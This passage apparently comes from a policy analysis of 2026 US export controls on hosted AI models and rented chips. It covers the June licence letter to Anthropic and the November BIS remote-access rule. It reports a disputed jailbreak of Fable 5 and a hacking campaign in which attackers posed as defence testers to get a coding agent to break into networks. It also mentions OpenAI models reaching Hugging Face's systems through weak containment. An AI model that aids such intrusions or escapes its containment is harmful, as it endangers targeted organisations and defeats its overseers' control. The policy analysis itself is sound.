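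Large fleets of chips also matter for defence. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while software maintainers have to find as many as they can. A country with more chips can search more of its own code before attackers do, which gives chip controls some indirect value even against attacks that need little computing power. This works only if companies run the searches and install the repairs.

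Chip limits can reduce how much a rival state does with AI at once. They cannot stop a single cyberattack, a request for help with a pathogen, or the use of a small model in a drone, and they do little about a campaign of a thousand attacks. For those dangers, a government has to rely on the safeguards and monitoring of whoever runs the model, or on defences outside AI. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting a model in use and found that 15 use technology already in commercial service. None was adequate against a capable state running the model on its own chips.

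## Controls on rented chips and hosted models

A company in Shanghai can rent AI chips in Malaysia or send questions to a model in Virginia without any goods crossing a border, where customs officers could stop them. Such remote access matters more as more of the world's computing goes to running models. In June 2026 the United States required a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models, and that November it required licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

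### The letter of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, shortly after releasing Fable 5 and the more specialised Mythos 5, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered a bank in Paris, a Brazilian student in Boston without permanent residence, and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

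Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. Within hours the company switched both models off for everyone, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

Commerce relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record of the models' hacking abilities gives that concern a factual basis, but knows of no earlier case in which officials used these grounds to restrict every foreigner in the world.

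Commerce normally uses such letters for dealings with particular buyers, often before it publishes a wider restriction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. The letter placed no restriction on Americans, so a Chinese intelligence officer could evade it by posing as an American customer in Chicago. This weakens one defense the government might offer, that a rule limited to China would be easy to evade because the officer could pose as a customer in another country, such as France.

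### The disputed jailbreak

The letter gave no details of the danger. Officials and their allies later said that a partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls reluctantly, after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

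Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before launch, testers from the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic added that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

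Outsiders cannot settle the factual dispute without the test results. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good argument for treating all developers alike, but it doesn't show that the ability was harmless, since an attacker also starts by finding flaws. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk, so people suspected the government was singling it out.

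Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and the standard he had applied. Their letter, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before Commerce names an emerging technology. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told another House committee that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the decision was based on a risk evaluation and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that assesses models. His answer left open whether the 2018 act required public notice.

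### How the restrictions ended

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

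Four days later he withdrew the June controls altogether, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as Miller reported. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security problems. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with tighter safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that only a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 by then, and that talks about other partners, including foreign ones, were continuing.

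The tighter safeguards suggest that Anthropic had something to improve, though a company may agree to changes it considers unnecessary when its main product is switched off. The episode also made the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409 look less voluntary. Kessler warned that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer bypassed the order's process. On the day Lutnick eased the restrictions, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials.

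### Is access an export?

No court has decided whether a company exports anything when a person abroad gets an answer from a model in the United States. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest case for export control, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees who handle them but hardly any customers. It could also prevent some of the researchers who repair the model's safeguards from working on it.

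The government could also base controls on a model's answers. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for building attack software might qualify. Commerce would then have to identify the dangerous answers. A ban on all foreign use would also block harmless answers, such as homework help, so officials would have to argue that the filters are too weak to separate harmless answers from dangerous ones.

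Commerce instead restricted access to the models themselves. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is hard to reconcile with the existing rules. A "deemed export" requires a release of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or code.

Commerce might reply that access to a model eventually gives foreign competitors the technology, because they can train their own models on its answers. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is persuasive, although a court might think that distilling a model is easier than reconstructing a large program.

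BIS's own past opinions also weaken the government's position. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency treated remote use of software or computing power as outside export control if the user received no code or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS needed new authority, but it does not prove that BIS lacks the power, since Congress sometimes confirms what the law already allows.

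On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule. This administration or another could try the same legal theory again.

### Allied dependence

Allied governments and businesses lost access to the models on the same evening as everyone else. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy, because the provider was obeying the law. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. They also report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

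Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. CEPA argues that the order was meant to stop attackers but hurt network defenders. When access returned on 26 June, the approved list favoured American defenders, so a hospital in Lyon had to wait longer than an American power company for the same help.

Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that people should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and that it may have reflected a real security concern. He is probably right about the motive, since American customers lost the models too. But the French complaint does not depend on the motive, because a country that relies on a foreign model for its defences is exposed whenever the model becomes unavailable, even by accident.

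Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. Europe, though a US ally, built its own system, Galileo, because no assurance of access was fully credible. Most countries cannot build their own frontier AI in the same way. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier systems, and the cost of the leading models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

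Countries can protect themselves more cheaply through treaties that guarantee access, shared regional data centres and the capacity to run models at home, though that capacity helps only if they have good models to run. Guaranteeing access would take away some of Washington's freedom of action, but it might keep allies from spending heavily on substitutes or turning to Chinese open-weight models.

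### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap. Exporters and data-centre operators need a licence to supply advanced chips when they know that a data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. BIS reviews applications case by case.

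"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. If a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the total is 15.8 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. With 700 H100s, the total would be 11.1 million and the supplier would not need a licence under this part of the rule. Splitting the 1,000 chips between two sites would not remove the requirement if the sites were linked, meaning that they share work and data as a single system.

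The licence requirement can also arise long after delivery. If a data centre starts with European customers and later takes on enough Chinese ones, BIS treats the new use as a transfer that needs a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that operators cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made product, although American export rules often exempt products with only a small share of American parts.

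Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". This part of the rule has the weakest legal basis, because the chips have already arrived and the operator may have broken no rule when it rented them out. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about such past arrangements contestable. The threat could still be effective, because a data centre without access to new American chips would soon fall behind.

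A second set of provisions requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt if their suppliers meet the reporting requirements, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. Commerce can add countries to the list, and it says it may punish governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in affected countries to persuade a foreign factory that their advanced chips are not meant for data centres.

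Finally, BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the classification for model weights that it had created under the AI Diffusion Rule. This left the control list with no entry for model weights, five months after Commerce had required a licence for a foreigner to query a model. To restrict another model, officials would have to write another letter or create a new category. Mayer Brown had suggested a temporary category that sets out the technical features of concern, which would at least let developers know in advance which models it covers.

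BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web. BIS still has to review the applications and check the reports. It has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

### What fits under the limit

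An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit allows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Suppose a developer trains a model on all of them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of their full 16-bit speed:

760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 2% of the American threshold for frontier models. At $2 an hour per chip, the rental would cost about $3.3 million. The same chips could do other work:

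| Use of 760 H100s | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat the final training run of DeepSeek V3 | About four months |
| Reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | About 13 months |
| Reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | More than ten years |
| Run copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 | About 30, at 24 chips each |
| Run agents on short tasks, at eight per chip | About 6,000 |
| Run agents that must keep very long records in memory | About 150 |

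The limit therefore prevents a Chinese company from training a frontier model at one foreign site without a licence, which is the purpose BIS emphasises. It restricts running models much less, although BIS also mentions that purpose. Six thousand agents are plenty for a cyber campaign or a research project, and a company could rent more from separate operators. Ten unconnected data centres just under the limit would provide 7,600 H100s, enough for about 60,000 agents. A large training run across those sites would need links between them, which might bring them under a single limit.

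TPP is also a poor measure for this purpose because it ignores memory speed. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 5,000 chips like the H20, which has slow arithmetic but fast memory. Those chips could generate answers for about 50,000 agents when memory is the bottleneck. BIS could reduce the gap by also counting memory speed.

A much lower limit would be hard to justify. The operator would have to investigate small Chinese businesses that rent a few servers to answer customers' questions, and the limit would still not rule out cyberattacks that need only five or six chips.

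### Different legal routes

| | Letter of June 2026 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Giving a foreign person access to either of two models | Supplying chips to a data centre that rents too much computing power to companies from listed countries |
| Who must comply | Anthropic | Chip exporters and data-centre operators |
| Whose access it limits | Every foreign person | Companies based in China, Macau and other embargoed countries, or owned from there |
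| Standard | None published | 12 million TPP |
| Time to adjust | None | 90 days for existing services |
| Status in early December | Withdrawn after 18 days | In force, with public comments until 19 January 2027 |

The November rule has a stronger legal basis for new shipments because BIS applied the licence requirement to the chip, which is clearly a controlled item, and treated remote access as the use that triggers it. In June, Commerce had to argue that access was itself an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without fully overturning it.

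The licence applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Virginia appears to fall outside it. American officials can at least question an American cloud company more easily than one in Johor, and the Remote Access Security Act could help to close the gap.

The rule is also better suited to holding back a rival state, because it targets companies from particular countries and doesn't restrict allies' own use of the chips. But a Malaysian operator now has to ask the US government before using chips it already owns to serve a large Chinese customer. The June letter mixed the two aims. Its stated concern was foreign military intelligence, but the dispute was about safeguards, and better safeguards also protect against misuse by Americans.

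### What providers can see and stop

A cloud company that rents out chips knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. It can also measure power and network traffic. It usually cannot see what customers compute, especially if they rent whole machines and encrypt their data. The company can cut off a customer, but it has little basis for refusing one task and allowing another.

The provider of a hosted model can see users' questions and the model's answers. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how useful this visibility can be. State-linked hackers built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and used it against targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. People stepped in at only a few decision points, while the agent explored networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine, sorted the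 stolen data and wrote reports on its own work.

Most of those steps passed through Anthropic's servers, and the company detected the campaign in September. A provider that detects such a campaign can close the accounts, warn the targets and train its filters on the pattern. A cloud company that had rented the hackers a few servers would have seen an ordinary customer with a steady workload.

The campaign also shows that a provider may act late. The hackers got the model's help by claiming to be testing defences, and a few intrusions succeeded. Each request can look legitimate because a network's owner might ask for the same thing, so the provider has to connect many requests before it can recognise an attack.

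Most of the hackers' tools were simple and freely available. The hackers needed the model mainly to carry out the work, and by July 2026 they could have found a substitute. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended network once in ten attempts. It could run on 24 rented chips, about 3% of the November limit, without any model provider monitoring its use.

### Customer checks and privacy

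The November rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including whether owners in the listed countries control them directly or indirectly. A Chinese company might rent computing power through a subsidiary in Singapore, which buys it from a local reseller. The data centre's contract would name only the reseller, so the data centre has to ask who the final users are and may have no way to check the answer.

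Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online, are exempt. This spares online shops and social media companies, but the operator must know what the chips are doing, because a cluster that ranks videos in the evening can run agents at night. Software that recognises workloads has not been shown to work when customers disguise them, so the exemption will depend heavily on what customers declare.

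Model providers have many more customers to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) told companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. A provider with hundreds of millions of users would then have to collect their passports or immigration papers, which would attract thieves. Determined users could still use someone else's identity. The Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

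Monitoring what customers do reveals more than checking who they are, but it intrudes more on their privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and find attacks spread over many requests. It acknowledges that this carries "real costs for us with customers". A law firm or hospital may have good reason not to want its questions stored on another company's servers for a month.

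False alarms add to the cost. Suppose that a model has 200 million users, of whom 2,000 are attackers, and that a monitor catches 90% of the attackers but wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand:

1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 200,000) ≈ 0.9%

With these illustrative numbers, fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be an attacker. The provider could not close every flagged account, so employees would have to read private conversations or ask for more evidence. Providers can reduce the problem by applying strict checks only to the riskiest abilities, such as writing working attacks on software.

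Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a broader shift from controlling items to controlling who may use a capability and for what. This leaves private companies to decide who gets access. They understand their models better than officials do, but they also have a financial reason to keep customers. When the government's standard is vague, they must judge for themselves how much suspicion is enough to act on. Published rules on what to record, how long to keep it and when to tell the authorities would make their decisions easier to check.

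Ansari found in *Beyond Training* that much of the technology for controlling rented chips and hosted models already exists. The main obstacles are therefore legal authority, identity fraud and privacy.

### Private chips and internal use

Both American actions depend on a provider that can refuse a customer. A Chinese company that runs an open-weight model on chips it houses itself has no such provider. The November rule does not affect the H100s already in China, legal or smuggled, and American licensing cannot control Huawei's chips inside China. Governments can limit how many chips such a company acquires later, but they must rely on ordinary intelligence work, deterrence and better defences to deal with what it does with the chips it already has.

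Developers' internal use of their models raises a similar problem in friendly countries. A company can run its newest model for months before any customer sees it, and the model's supervisors work for the company that wants results from it. In July, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems with no customer involved. Woodward and Rogoyski blame weak containment more than the models' abilities, and argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how companies deploy their models.

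The June letter did restrict internal use, but only by foreign nationals. A foreign engineer at Anthropic lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, while an American colleague could have run it on the same task. An engineer's nationality does not affect whether a test environment is secure. Officials would learn more if developers had to isolate risky tests, keep records of what their agents do and report escapes quickly. California requires summaries of internal risks, but these rely on the company's own assessment. When a developer runs its own model in its own data centre, there is no separate cloud company or model provider to ask, so an outside inspector would need access to the developer's systems and records.
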